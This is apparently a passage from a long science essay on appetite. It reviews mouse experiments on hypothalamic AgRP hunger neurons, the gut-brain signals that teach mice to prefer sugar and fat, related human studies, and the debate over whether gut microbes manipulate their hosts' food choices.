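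Active AgRP neurons release three chemical messengers: GABA, neuropeptide Y (NPY) and agouti-related peptide, which gives the cells their name. All three mostly inhibit other neurons. One major target is the paraventricular hypothalamus, where many neurons restrain eating. AgRP neurons promote eating partly by silencing these neurons.

Their fibres also run to other parts of the brain, and each neuron seems to supply mainly one region. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) used light to stimulate the fibres in six regions separately. Mice ate more when the stimulated fibres were in the paraventricular hypothalamus, the lateral hypothalamus or one part of the thalamus, but not when they were in the central amygdala or two regions of the brainstem. Several routes can therefore produce eating, and the others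 presumably serve other effects of hunger.

### Activating and destroying the neurons

In the experiment where activating 800 AgRP neurons was enough to make mice eat, the mice ate more when the light activated more neurons, flashed faster or stayed on longer, according to *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*. The neurons thus affected how much the mice ate as well as whether they ate. Eating did not depend on shutting down the neighbouring POMC neurons, which restrain appetite, so AgRP neurons can promote eating by themselves.

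Adult mice eat far less after their AgRP neurons are killed. Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, so that injecting the toxin would kill those cells and spare the rest. Within five days, adults that received two injections into muscle, two days apart, were eating less than a fifth of their normal amount. They lost about 20% of their body weight, and the researchers had to put them down. The mice drank more than before, so they could still reach the feeding tubes and lick, and mice given liquid food by tube survived. They had apparently stopped eating because they had lost the motivation to eat.

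Newborns responded very differently. Mice given the toxin on their first day of life lost about 85% of the cells, yet at nine weeks they ate as much as their littermates, even after a fast, and weighed only about 11% less. Most also survived a second dose as adults, which suggests that their brains had compensated for the loss and were not just relying on the remaining cells.

For years textbooks repeated the finding that adult mice starve when their AgRP neurons are killed, but a later experiment contradicts it. Medical Xpress' *AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus may not be essential* (2023) describes how two laboratories, one in Texas and one in China, killed the neurons in adult mice by different methods. The Texas group put low doses of diphtheria toxin into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, and the Chinese group used a gene that makes cells destroy themselves. Neither method changed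 how much the mice normally ate or weighed. High doses of the toxin did reduce eating and weight, but they had the same effect in ordinary mice and could kill them, so the researchers suspect that general poisoning explains the starvation seen in earlier work.

This explanation seems incomplete. In the experiments by Luquet and colleagues, toxin injected into the abdomen occasionally killed control mice, but control mice injected in muscle kept their weight and survived. Still, two unrelated methods produced the same result in 2023, which is hard to dismiss. The disagreement continues, and *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* (2026) still treats the loss of these neurons in adulthood as fatal.

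The two sides agree more about what happens when food is scarce. In the 2023 experiments, mice without AgRP neurons ate less than normal after a fast. Such mice can die if ordinary chow is available for only part of each day, though they survive on high-fat food. They die from a fall in body temperature rather than from eating less. Mice that lose these neurons as newborns do not compensate fully either. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of the neurons soon after birth were worse at learning where to find food in a maze, but did normally on memory tests that did not involve food.

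*Identification of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding* (2024) describes a second group of AgRP cells, in the hindbrain, that can also make mice eat. Activating them made mice overeat and gain weight even after researchers had destroyed the AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus. So although activating the hypothalamic neurons reliably makes a full mouse eat, a mouse with food always in its cage may be able to eat ordinary meals without them.

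### Quiet before the first bite

Until 2015, the accepted account was that hormones slowly raise the activity of AgRP neurons during a fast, this activity drives the animal to eat, and eating restores hormone levels until the activity subsides. But nobody had recorded these neurons in an awake animal behaving normally. When several groups did, they found that the neurons became less active long before eating could have restored hormone levels.

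Chen and colleagues kept mice without food overnight and then put a pellet of chow in the cage. The glow from the AgRP neurons fell by 37%, mostly in about the first 20 seconds. On average, 96% of the change was complete before the mouse took its first bite. A rubber stopper about the size of the pellet had little effect. Peanut butter, which mice prefer to chow, reduced the glow by 54%, and the glow fell almost as quickly when the peanut butter was in a container that let the mice see and smell it but not eat it.

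Hunger and food quality both affected the response. In mice that had eaten freely, chow did not change the neurons' glow, but peanut butter still reduced it by 24%. When hungry mice got peanut butter first, chow had no further effect. When they got chow first, peanut butter still reduced the glow, but by less than it did alone. The neurons seem to respond to roughly how good the coming meal will be.

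If AgRP activity makes a mouse eat but has largely gone by the time the mouse starts, something else must keep it eating. Researchers missed this problem in early experiments because they used light to keep the neurons active throughout the meal, which is nearly the reverse of what happens in a normal hungry mouse.

### Relief or reward?

Hunger may drive eating because it is unpleasant and animals learn to do whatever makes it stop. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided the activation of their AgRP neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Mice came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing these neurons. They also learned to avoid the activation of neurons that promote thirst. In this account, the sudden drop in AgRP activity at the sight of food is useful because the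 relief teaches the mouse which sights and smells lead to a meal.

This is close to Hull's theory, with the fall in drive now visible in identified cells. It also fits the reductionist's premise that to want food is to have a signal that eating will reduce. But Betley's mice would not work to turn their AgRP neurons off, and a later attempt by another laboratory also failed. This result fits badly because an animal will usually press a lever to end a state it finds unpleasant.

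Chen, Lin and colleagues, from that other laboratory, proposed a different explanation in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). They tried to reproduce the natural order of events, in which hunger comes before food. They took well-fed mice at a time of day when mice eat little, stimulated their AgRP neurons with light for an hour with no food in the cage, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about half an hour. Making the mice wait 30 minutes between the light and the food reduced intake only slightly.

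The urge also made the mice work for food. When each pellet required more lever presses than the last, stimulated mice pressed the lever that delivered food 223 times on average and a useless lever only 28 times. Thirst did not last as hunger did. Mice licked at a water spout about 500 times while light activated their thirst neurons, but activating the neurons for an hour beforehand had no effect on later drinking. The explanation for hunger may therefore not apply to other drives, even closely related ones.

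To find out how the lasting urge motivates the mice, Chen and colleagues offered them strawberry and orange gels without calories. On four days they stimulated each mouse's AgRP neurons before giving it the flavour it liked less, and gave the other flavour without stimulation. The mice came to prefer the flavour that followed stimulation. In another experiment, mice with free access to food pressed a lever to switch on their own AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time. They kept pressing in a session without food, but mice that had learned about the lever without food present hardly pressed it. The activity is therefore not rewarding in itself, but seems to become worth having because it makes food better, much as someone might take a long walk before a big dinner to work up an appetite.

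This is hard to explain with a strict drive-reduction theory. In Keramati and Gutkin's equations, an animal gains nothing by making itself hungrier before a meal. If AgRP activity is the drive, the mice should not have pressed the lever. A defender of the theory could add that hunger also makes food taste better, but then some of the reward comes from something other than relief from hunger.

Chen and colleagues point out that Betley's group tested what AgRP activity is like for a mouse while it continues and there is no food, whereas their own group tested what remains after the activity has stopped. They accept that an unpleasant signal might still help drive the search for food.

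### How the urge outlasts the activity

*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019), from the same laboratory as Chen's experiments, traced the lasting urge to NPY, one of the three messengers. The researchers compared mice that lacked NPY, mice whose AgRP neurons could not release GABA, and mice in which the pathway that agouti-related peptide acts on was already blocked. They stimulated the neurons for 15 minutes without food and then let the mice eat for an hour. The mice without NPY ate no more than usual, while the other two groups ate more.

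In another test, researchers switched a light on and off every two minutes for two hours, with food always available. Normal mice ate equally whether the light was on or off. Mice without NPY ate while the light was on and stopped within seconds when it went off. When the researchers used a virus to restore NPY only in the AgRP neurons, these mice kept eating while the light was off. The researchers estimated that the urge to eat takes about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to fade, which is long enough to last from when a mouse finds food until it finishes eating.

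In 2026 Bacharach and colleagues described how NPY might affect the brain's reward system. Activating AgRP neurons greatly increased the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when mice were given chow, but it did not by itself raise the average dopamine level there. It also reduced the response to cocaine. Unfamiliar chocolate pellets produced a modest response at first and a much larger one after the mice had tried them, so a mouse must partly learn what counts as food before hunger can make it more attractive.

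AgRP neurons affect dopamine neurons indirectly. They release NPY, which inhibits a group of cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus, and somewhere further along the path the dopamine neurons receive less inhibition. In brain slices from stimulated mice, small inhibitory signals reached the dopamine neurons about half as often as normal.

The dopamine mattered most at the start of a meal. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the neurons between the tenth and fifteenth minutes did not have this effect. When the researchers silenced them only as a mouse approached the food, the mouse approached just as often but ate less. Seeking food and eating it therefore depend on partly different mechanisms, even though AgRP neurons can set off both.

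Bacharach and colleagues argue that these results reconcile the two sides, because hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Their experiments directly support the claim about reward, with evidence from dopamine, but they rely on Betley's results for the claim that hunger is unpleasant. If they are right, a hungry mouse wants both the end of the unpleasant state and the food itself, which hunger has made more attractive. The salt-starved rats showed something similar when they ran to a lever they had hated.

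### How calories keep the neurons quiet

The smell of food can silence AgRP neurons without providing any calories. To test the effect of the calories themselves, Beutler and colleagues (2017) infused food straight into the stomachs of mice, so the mice could not see, smell or taste it. The neurons still became less active, though over minutes rather than seconds, and their activity fell in proportion to the number of calories. Calories from fat, sugar and protein had similar effects. The gut hormones CCK and PYY contributed to the fall, as did serotonin from the gut. Leptin changed the neurons' activity only over hours.

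Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-Ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, similarly concluded that food cues cause a quick, brief fall in AgRP neuron activity, while calories cause a slower, lasting one. The first response works like a forecast that the second confirms or corrects. Animals also learn from gut signals which foods to seek, which is a separate line of research.

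Researchers are still identifying gut signals. According to *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025), nutrients cannot fully inhibit AgRP neurons without the hormone GIP, but they can without GLP-1, the hormone that the best-known weight-loss drugs imitate. A drug can therefore affect appetite through a hormone's receptor even if the natural hormone does not have the same effect after a meal.

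Leptin may also act on AgRP neurons largely through other cells. *Leptin-sensitive hypothalamic Lepr+/Glp1r+ neurons limit hyperphagia and weight gain in diet-induced obesity* (2026) found that after a night without food, ordinary obese mice ate about half as many calories as lean mice. Obese mice ate about as much as lean ones if leptin could not act on one group of neurons that inhibits AgRP cells. High leptin was evidently still limiting how much the ordinary obese mice ate after a fast, although it had not kept them from becoming obese.

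### People born without leptin

Recording from AgRP neurons requires genetic engineering and a fibre deep in the brain, so researchers know far less about these cells in people. The strongest human evidence comes from the few people who have a rare inherited inability to make working leptin. They are intensely hungry from early childhood, become severely obese and may demand food soon after a meal. Daily leptin injections greatly reduce their hunger, and they lose a great deal of weight, mostly because they eat less.

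In *Leptin Regulates Striatal Regions and Human Eating Behavior*, Farooqi and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of two such patients as they looked at pictures of food, before and after seven days of leptin treatment. Before treatment, the patients wanted the foods they liked even when they had just eaten, and the more they liked a food, the more active their nucleus accumbens was, whether or not they had eaten. After treatment, activity rose with liking only when they were fasting, as it does in other people. Two patients is a small sample, but the condition is so rare that larger groups are hard to find, and their eating changed too much for chance or expectation to explain.

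The complete absence of a single hormone, leptin, therefore comes close to controlling human hunger. But differences in leptin may not explain why one person eats more than another, since most people with obesity already have plenty of it and giving them more has had little effect. The two patients in the scanner also still liked some foods more than others, so the missing hormone explains why they wanted food so strongly and so often, but not which food they wanted.

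Evidence from people without the condition is consistent with the mouse work but less direct. Bacharach and colleagues cite studies in which fasting increased people's brain responses to food and pictures of food, but those studies don't show that AgRP neurons caused the increase.

### Hunger that runs ahead of the body

If the sight of food can quiet AgRP neurons before a meal, an empty feeder might activate them before the body runs short of energy. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* by recording the neurons in mice continuously for almost a day. They took away the food just as the lights went out, when mice normally begin to eat most. AgRP activity rose sharply within an hour and was near its peak after about two. Yet an hour without food had not measurably changed blood levels of ghrelin, insulin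 or leptin.

When the researchers removed the food three or six hours earlier, AgRP activity still peaked soon after dark. This suggested that looking for food and not finding it triggered the activity. To check, they trained mice to get every pellet by poking their noses into a feeder, and then stopped the pellets overnight. The mice poked rapidly at first and gradually gave up. AgRP activity increased after each poke that brought no pellet, and its overall level rose as the mice poked less.

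The signal comes partly from a small group of neurons in the paraventricular hypothalamus that excite the AgRP neurons. Silencing the paraventricular neurons delayed the rise in AgRP activity by nearly two hours. Silencing them for weeks made mice eat less, even though food was always available. But silencing them briefly after an overnight fast did not reduce how much the mice ate, perhaps because hormones had changed and could sustain the hunger without them.

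Walker and colleagues speculate that the mice become aware that there is no food. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require awareness, is that the mice had learned to expect a pellet after each poke and their brains detect when none comes. Either way, something the mice have learned about their surroundings changes the activity of their hunger neurons while their hormones stay the same.

Hunger is a simple signal only in a limited sense. Activating a few hundred AgRP neurons is enough to send a full mouse to its food, but nobody could work out how active those neurons are from the animal's fuel reserves and hormones alone. Two mice with identical blood could differ in AgRP activity because one smells peanut butter and the other has just found its feeder empty. Someone who thinks simple bodily signals drive motivation could reply that AgRP activity is itself the simple signal, whatever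 causes it. But that signal would then depend on what the animal expects to find as well as on the state of its body.

The same may be true of the person who left the meeting for a sandwich. Suppose the person finds the café closed. If human AgRP neurons behave like those of mice, this discovery could make the neurons more active, even though the person has no less fuel than a minute earlier. The belief that the café was open would then have been affecting the hunger neurons, although it had seemed separate from the steps leading from energy deficit to lunch.

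## How does the gut teach the brain which foods to want?

Hunger may explain why the sandwich buyer wants food, but not why they prefer one café's sandwiches to another's. Learning is part of the explanation. After a meal, cells in the intestine detect some of its nutrients and send signals that can make the flavour just tasted more attractive. Researchers can study this by comparing sugar with calorie-free sweeteners, because both taste sweet but only sugar has this effect in the gut.

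### Learning to tell sugar from sweetener

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice two bottles. One held glucose at about the strength of a soft drink, and the other held the sweetener acesulfame K at a concentration that mice find about equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Within a day their preference had changed markedly, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing but the glucose.

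The mice apparently learned from a particular kind of molecule, rather than from taste or calories. Mice bred without the sweet taste receptor made the same switch. Mice also came to prefer a chemical relative of glucose that the body cannot use as fuel, but not fructose, which does contain calories. In nature, the kind of molecule they learned from is a good sign that calories are on the way. The gut therefore seems to add a second estimate of a food's value to the one from taste and smell in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The unusable sugar distorts this second estimate, much as saccharin distorts the one from taste.

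The vagus nerve carries the signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the brainstem. Sugar activated neurons there even when Tan and colleagues infused it directly into the gut, but not after they cut the nerve. They then silenced the sugar-activated neurons in six mice. These mice still preferred sweet drinks to plain water, but they never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener.

The researchers also created a preference artificially. They gave mice a choice of cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and added a drug to the less sweet one. In eight mice, they had altered the brainstem neurons so that the drug would activate them. These mice took 18% of their drink from the less sweet bottle before the training and 61% afterwards. In ordinary mice, the share rose only from 19% to 21%. Tan and colleagues call the change in the altered mice a complete switch, which slightly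 overstates it, since those mice still took 39% of their drink from the sweeter bottle.

### The cells that detect the sugar

Physiologists long assumed that the gut reported on food only by releasing hormones, which take minutes or hours to act. Kaelberer, Buchanan and colleagues (2018), in *A gut-brain neural circuit for nutrient sensory transduction*, found a faster route. Some hormone-releasing cells in the gut lining also form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, with the vagus nerve. The researchers named them neuropod cells. (The cells also respond to flagellin, a bacterial protein, so microbes might be able to use the same route.)

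To find the connection, the researchers used a rabies virus modified to infect these gut cells and then cross a single synapse. In the strictest version of this test, the virus visibly reached the vagal neurons in only two of nine mice. Experiments in a dish strengthen the case, because vagal neurons grown alone did not respond to glucose, but those connected to gut cells did. When the researchers activated the gut cells with light, the connected neurons responded within 60 to 800 milliseconds.

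In living mice, the nerve's response to sugar peaked after about a minute and a half. Blocking glutamate, a common messenger between neurons, weakened and delayed the response. Blocking the hormone CCK did not affect the first two minutes of the response but shortened the rest. The same type of cell can therefore send a fast signal by releasing glutamate at its synapse and a slower one by releasing CCK.

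None of this shows that mice use neuropod cells when they choose a drink. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, by silencing the cells with light while mice drank. The usual glass fibres for delivering light pierced the intestine, so the team made a flexible one that could last for weeks in a moving gut.

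Eight mice had a stable preference for sucrose over the sweetener sucralose. When light silenced their neuropod cells, sucrose made up only 59% of what they drank in an hour, compared with 91% in littermates whose cells did not respond to the light. The mice drank as much in total as before, and their preference returned once the light was off. Blocking glutamate inside the intestine had a similar effect in four ordinary mice, reducing the share of sucrose from 82% to 44%. Neuropod cells also respond to sucralose, but they pass that signal on with a different messenger, ATP.

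The speed of the change is surprising because these mice had already learned which drink they preferred. If the flavour of sucrose had taken on a lasting value of its own, silencing the gut cells for an hour should have made little difference. The mice seem instead to have relied on signals that arrived as they drank, perhaps because the two drinks taste too similar to tell apart by mouth. In that case, the gut keeps guiding the choice even after the mice have learned their preference.

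### From the vagus nerve to dopamine

If signals from the gut act as a reward, an animal should work to receive them even without food. *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward* (2018) tested this by using light to activate the vagal neurons that serve the gut. Animals repeatedly triggered the light and came to prefer flavours and places paired with it. The stimulation also released dopamine from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region. Only the neurons on the right side had these effects. By contrast, mice avoid activation of AgRP neurons when no food is available.

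Nutrients in the gut release dopamine in the upper part of the striatum, a structure involved in reward and action, while pleasant tastes release it in the lower part, according to *Separate gut-brain circuits for fat and sugar reinforcement combine to promote overeating* (McDougle, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024). The upper part is called the dorsal striatum.

McDougle and colleagues tested whether fat and sugar signals take the same route from the gut to the brain. They watched vagal neurons in live mice while infusing sugar or corn oil into the intestine. About 17% of the neurons responded, and few responded to both. The researchers then used a genetic method to mark the neurons active during a particular infusion, and killed the marked cells. To test learning, they let mice drink a new, calorie-free flavour while a tube delivered fat or sugar to the stomach. Mice without the fat-sensing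 neurons learned to prefer a flavour that came with sugar but not one that came with fat. Mice without the sugar-sensing neurons did the reverse.

That double result is valuable because damage to the vagus may reduce motivation in general, and a mouse that had only lost its motivation would have failed to learn about both fat and sugar. A 2026 review, *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, describes an experiment in which animals could still learn a task after the nerve was cut below the diaphragm, but completed fewer trials. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (2026) reports that an intact gut-to-brain connection matters for the rewarding effects of drugs as well as tasty food.

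If the routes are separate, a food that contains both fat and sugar should activate both routes. Fifteen mice licked nearly twice as much of a fat and sugar mixture as of either nutrient alone, although all the drinks had the same calories. Five mice also licked more for the mixture when it went straight into the stomach, so they were not responding to its taste. The mixture triggered more dopamine release than fat alone, but McDougle and colleagues did not compare its dopamine release with that of sugar alone.

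Older experiments complicate this account. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, lists several studies in which rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus below the diaphragm. McDougle and colleagues reply that such surgery is crude. Some operations spare the branch that runs to the liver, which carries part of the sugar signal, and all of them also cut the fibres that control the gut. The spared branch could explain some of the surviving preferences. The damage to gut control is a weaker explanation, because it would be expected to disrupt learning rather than preserve it. Glucose may also have a second route to the brain, which animals can rely on after losing the first. If so, the recent experiments show that the vagus normally carries the signal, but not that it is the only route that can.

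### Evidence from people

Researchers cannot silence neuropod cells in human volunteers, so the human evidence is much less direct. Buchanan and colleagues grew intestinal tissue from one human donor and found that it released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose. Charles Zuker, whose laboratory ran Tan's experiments, believes people have essentially the same glucose-sensing pathway, according to a release from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. He is probably right, but having the pathway does not show how much it affects what people eat. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) makes this point about children, whose food choices we cannot infer from the animal experiments.

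The closest human equivalent of the mouse experiments is to add a nearly tasteless carbohydrate to one of two flavoured drinks, then see whether people come to prefer that drink's flavour. Results have been less consistent than in rodents, perhaps because adults have decades of experience with flavours and a few extra drinks in a laboratory add little to it.

Researchers also look for signs of past learning. *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (DiFeliceantonio, 2018) reports an experiment in which people in a brain scanner bid money for snacks shown in pictures. Some snacks were mostly fat, such as cheese, some were mostly carbohydrate, such as pretzels, and some were high in both, such as cookies. People bid more for the snacks that combined the two, even though they had rated all three kinds as equally likeable and the portions had equal calories. The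 higher bids came with a greater response in the dorsal striatum, where nutrients trigger dopamine release in mice.

The parallel with McDougle's mice is striking, but the volunteers were looking at pictures of food, not eating it, so any influence from the gut must have come from earlier meals. FoodNavigator's *Fat-carb combo intensifies brain reward signals and triggers overeating* (2018) notes that the researchers did not measure how often people ate each food, so habit could account for some of the difference.

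*Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight but Not in Overweight or Obesity* (2021) repeated the auction with 60 Americans, this time asking how often they ate each snack. The 30 people of healthy weight placed extra value on the combination of fat and carbohydrate, but the 30 with overweight or obesity did not. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that a stronger reward from such foods makes people gain weight, since one would expect the effect to be at least as large in the heavier group. Perhaps the gut's signals weaken as people gain weight, or as their diet changes.

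Experiments with feeding tubes are the clearest sign that a nutrient in the human gut affects the brain's reward regions even when it isn't tasted. *In defense of pleasure*, a 2025 article on food reward and obesity, describes how fat delivered through a tube in the nose reduced activity in the striatum, one of those regions, in people with healthy weight but not in people with obesity. Losing 10% of their body weight did not restore the response. The experiments don't show that anyone came to want a food as a result.

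A snack trial did find a change in what people wanted. Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing in humans*, randomly assigned people of normal weight to eat a daily snack for eight weeks on top of their usual diet. One group's snack was high in fat and sugar, and the other's had the same calories but was low in both. By the end, the first group liked a low-fat test food less than before, and their brains responded more strongly to food. The groups did not differ in weight gain or in blood measures such as cholesterol, so weight gain does not explain the change in liking.

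Random assignment makes this the best evidence that eating a food regularly can change people's preferences. The experiment does not isolate the gut's role, because the volunteers tasted their snacks every day and may have just grown used to richer food. *In defense of pleasure* suggests that the gut had become less sensitive to fat, but bases this on animal experiments. It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Marc Tittgemeyer, one of the researchers, argues in a release from DZD, the German diabetes research centre, that new connections in the brain do not dissolve quickly, but the release presents the lasting preference as an assumption.

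### Causes that people cannot report

Guillaume de Lartigue, who led McDougle's study, told Technology Networks that communication between gut and brain "happens below the level of consciousness". The mouse experiments cannot establish this, because they show that a preference can form without taste but provide little evidence of what a mouse feels. The claim is plausible for people, though, since few would say they can feel glucose reaching the intestine.

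The auctions give a better reason to distrust people's accounts of their own tastes. Volunteers said they liked the three kinds of snack equally but then paid more for one of them. The 2021 study also cites earlier evidence that the value people place on a food follows its actual energy density rather than their estimate of it. People were apparently responding to something they could not accurately report. That could be a signal from the gut, but energy-dense foods also tend to feel rich and creamy in the mouth, which people can notice.

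So the sandwich buyer who says this café has the best bread may be sincere and still leave out part of the reason for going there. Previous lunches there may have delivered fat and starch together, and the buyer's brain may have attributed their effect to the bread. The bread's taste could matter too. Tan's mice still preferred sweet drinks to water after they could no longer learn from gut signals, so a taste can attract an animal independently of what happens later in the intestine.

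Other preferences depend even less on the gut. A person with diabetes may choose a drink with sweetener instead of sugar every day because a doctor has explained what sugar would do. If people learn as mice do, signals from the gut steer this person towards the sugary drink, but they avoid it and can explain exactly why.

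## Do gut microbes influence what animals eat?

The gut cells that help a mouse learn to prefer sugar are close to a dense population of bacteria, which also live on what the mouse eats. A bacterium that could alter those cells' signals might change its own food supply. Some biologists think gut bacteria evolved to do this. If they are right, some of the bodily signals behind an animal's appetite exist because they benefit the bacteria.

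### The manipulation hypothesis

Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014) argue in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* that gut microbes could evolve to influence what their host eats, because different microbes grow best on different foods. *Prevotella* grows best on carbohydrates, fibre favours *Bifidobacterium*, and some people in Japan carry bacteria that digest seaweed. The host's diet therefore affects which microbes multiply. A strain that happened to make its host eat more of the food it grows best on would leave more descendants, so natural selection could spread the trait even if the extra food harmed the host.

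Alcock and colleagues propose two ways a gut microbe could influence what its host eats. It could cause cravings for the foods it specialises in, or for foods that suppress its competitors. Or it could make the host feel bad until the host eats something that helps the microbe. Many gut bacteria produce toxins when nutrients run short, and some bacterial proteins activate pain receptors, so the host could feel discomfort when the microbe lacks food. Alcock and colleagues suggest infant colic as a possible example. Babies with colic have unusual gut bacteria and cry inconsolably, and crying may lead parents to feed them more.

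Gut microbes could affect appetite in several ways. Some bacteria make molecules that resemble the appetite hormones leptin, ghrelin and PYY. Mice fed *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* swam for longer than other mice in a cylinder of water they could not escape, but not after researchers had cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. The clearest case of a microbe increasing its own food supply is *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, which feeds on sugars in gut mucus and causes the gut lining to secrete more of them.

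These examples make manipulation plausible, but none shows a microbe changing its host's diet for the microbe's own benefit. In one, germ-free mice have more sweet receptors in the gut and a stronger preference for sweet things than ordinary mice, so an ordinary mouse's microbes seem to weaken its taste for sugar rather than strengthen it. Alcock and colleagues also mention that people who crave chocolate have different microbial products in their urine from people who are indifferent to it, even when both eat the same diet. As with coffee, years of eating habits could have caused the difference.

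The hypothesis makes testable predictions. An animal given a seaweed-digesting microbe should come to like seaweed. An animal kept on a monotonous diet should come to prefer that diet, because the diet favours microbes that specialise in it. If cravings come from nutrient shortages instead, the animal should seek foods that contain what the diet lacks. Alcock and colleagues also expect less diverse gut communities to cause stronger cravings, because a single abundant strain could produce more of any chemical that affects the host.

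### Why a manipulator might lose

Johnson (2018), in *Relationship between the gut microbiome and behaviour*, presents a reply developed with the Oxford biologist Kevin Foster. Johnson counts a microbe's effect on its host as manipulation only if the effect improves the microbe's survival or reproduction. Researchers therefore have to show both that the microbe changes the host's behaviour and that the microbe benefits from the change. The benefit is difficult to show even for well-known parasites.

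Johnson's main objection is that a manipulating strain pays the whole cost of manipulation but shares the benefit. Suppose two strains live on the same food and differ only in that one makes a chemical that causes the host to crave it. Making the chemical reduces that strain's growth by a fraction c in each generation, and the extra food multiplies the growth of both strains by b. After t generations,

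manipulators ÷ non-manipulators = starting ratio × [(1 − c)b ÷ b]ᵗ = starting ratio × (1 − c)ᵗ.

Both strains eat the extra food that the craving brings in, so the benefit b cancels out. If making the chemical slows growth by 1%, the ratio of the manipulating strain to the other halves about every 69 generations. A host lives through many bacterial generations, so the manipulating strain should eventually disappear. Even if a strain has a food source to itself, mutants that stop making the chemical can replace it.

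Alcock and colleagues agree with Johnson that microbial diversity makes manipulation harder, but they disagree about whether an ordinary gut is diverse enough to prevent it. Johnson thinks it usually is, because a human gut contains hundreds to thousands of competing species and strains, and even the abundant ones typically make up only a few percent of the total.

The objection is weaker when manipulating the host takes almost no extra resources, for instance when a microbe's waste product happens to affect the host's brain. Johnson accepts that such a trait could last a long time. Johnson also describes *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes gut infections, as a likely exception. Sick animals often stop eating, which may starve the infection, but this bacterium seems to suppress the loss of appetite through the vagus nerve. Few competitors share the benefit, because the bacterium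 can dominate the gut for a short time and infections with several strains are rare. The infected hosts also seemed to do better when they kept eating.

For most gut microbes, Johnson prefers other explanations. A chemical that affects behaviour may be a by-product of a microbe's growth, or the microbe may make it to change its immediate surroundings, such as the gut's mucus or movement. Animals may also have evolved to depend on their microbes, or to use them as a source of information about food and disease.

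Experiments could help distinguish these explanations. If the chemical is a by-product of something useful to the microbe, a strain that makes it should outgrow one that does not, even in a dish with no host. If the chemical helps the microbe by changing the gut, the strain should have an advantage only inside an animal. If it helps by changing the host's behaviour, the strain should have no growth advantage over its neighbours in either place, and will probably grow a little more slowly.

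### Experiments on food choice

Fruit flies, which get most of their protein from yeast, show the strongest effect of microbes on food choice. In *Commensal bacteria and essential amino acids control food choice behavior and reproduction*, Leitão-Gonçalves, Carvalho-Santos and colleagues (2017) fed flies a diet made from purified ingredients, which let them leave out one nutrient at a time. The flies developed a strong appetite for yeast when their diet lacked any one of the ten essential amino acids, which flies cannot make themselves. Removing vitamins, metals or sterols did not have this effect. Like the salt-starved rats, the flies wanted a food that supplied what their bodies lacked.

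The researchers then gave some flies a mixture of five species of gut bacteria. On a diet without the amino acid histidine, untreated flies sought out yeast, but flies with the bacteria did not. Each group went through 20 to 30 tests. The result was the same whichever essential amino acid was missing, and even when all ten were. The bacteria also reversed the sharp fall in egg laying that the poor diet caused. On this laboratory diet, the bacteria came close to controlling one appetite, because their presence largely determined whether a deprived fly went looking for yeast.

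EvMed Review, a site about evolution and medicine, presented the fly experiment as support for the manipulation hypothesis, which seems to overstate the evidence. The bacteria removed an appetite rather than creating one for the food they grow on, and the flies benefited by laying more eggs. Leitão-Gonçalves and colleagues found no evidence that the bacteria restored the missing amino acids. *Metabolic cross-feeding in imbalanced diets allows gut microbes to improve reproduction* traces the effect to a partnership between two of the species. *Acetobacter pomorum* helps *Lactobacillus plantarum* grow when the diet lacks isoleucine, an amino acid that *L. plantarum* needs but cannot make. The exchange that helps the bacteria grow on a poor diet also changes the fly's appetite, as one would expect if the change in appetite were a by-product.

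Flies ate more of a food when it contained the bacteria. This result fits manipulation better, because eating the food would help the bacteria get into new guts. But adult flies lose many of their gut bacteria when they move to fresh food, and they do better with the bacteria than without them. The attraction could therefore just as well have evolved because it helps flies replace useful bacteria.

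The most direct test in mammals is Trevelline and Kohl (2022), *The gut microbiome influences host diet selection behavior*. They gave germ-free mice the gut microbes of three wild rodent species: a herbivore, an omnivore and the mostly carnivorous southern grasshopper mouse. They then let the mice choose between diets with different amounts of protein and carbohydrate. The experiment used 30 mice, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service.

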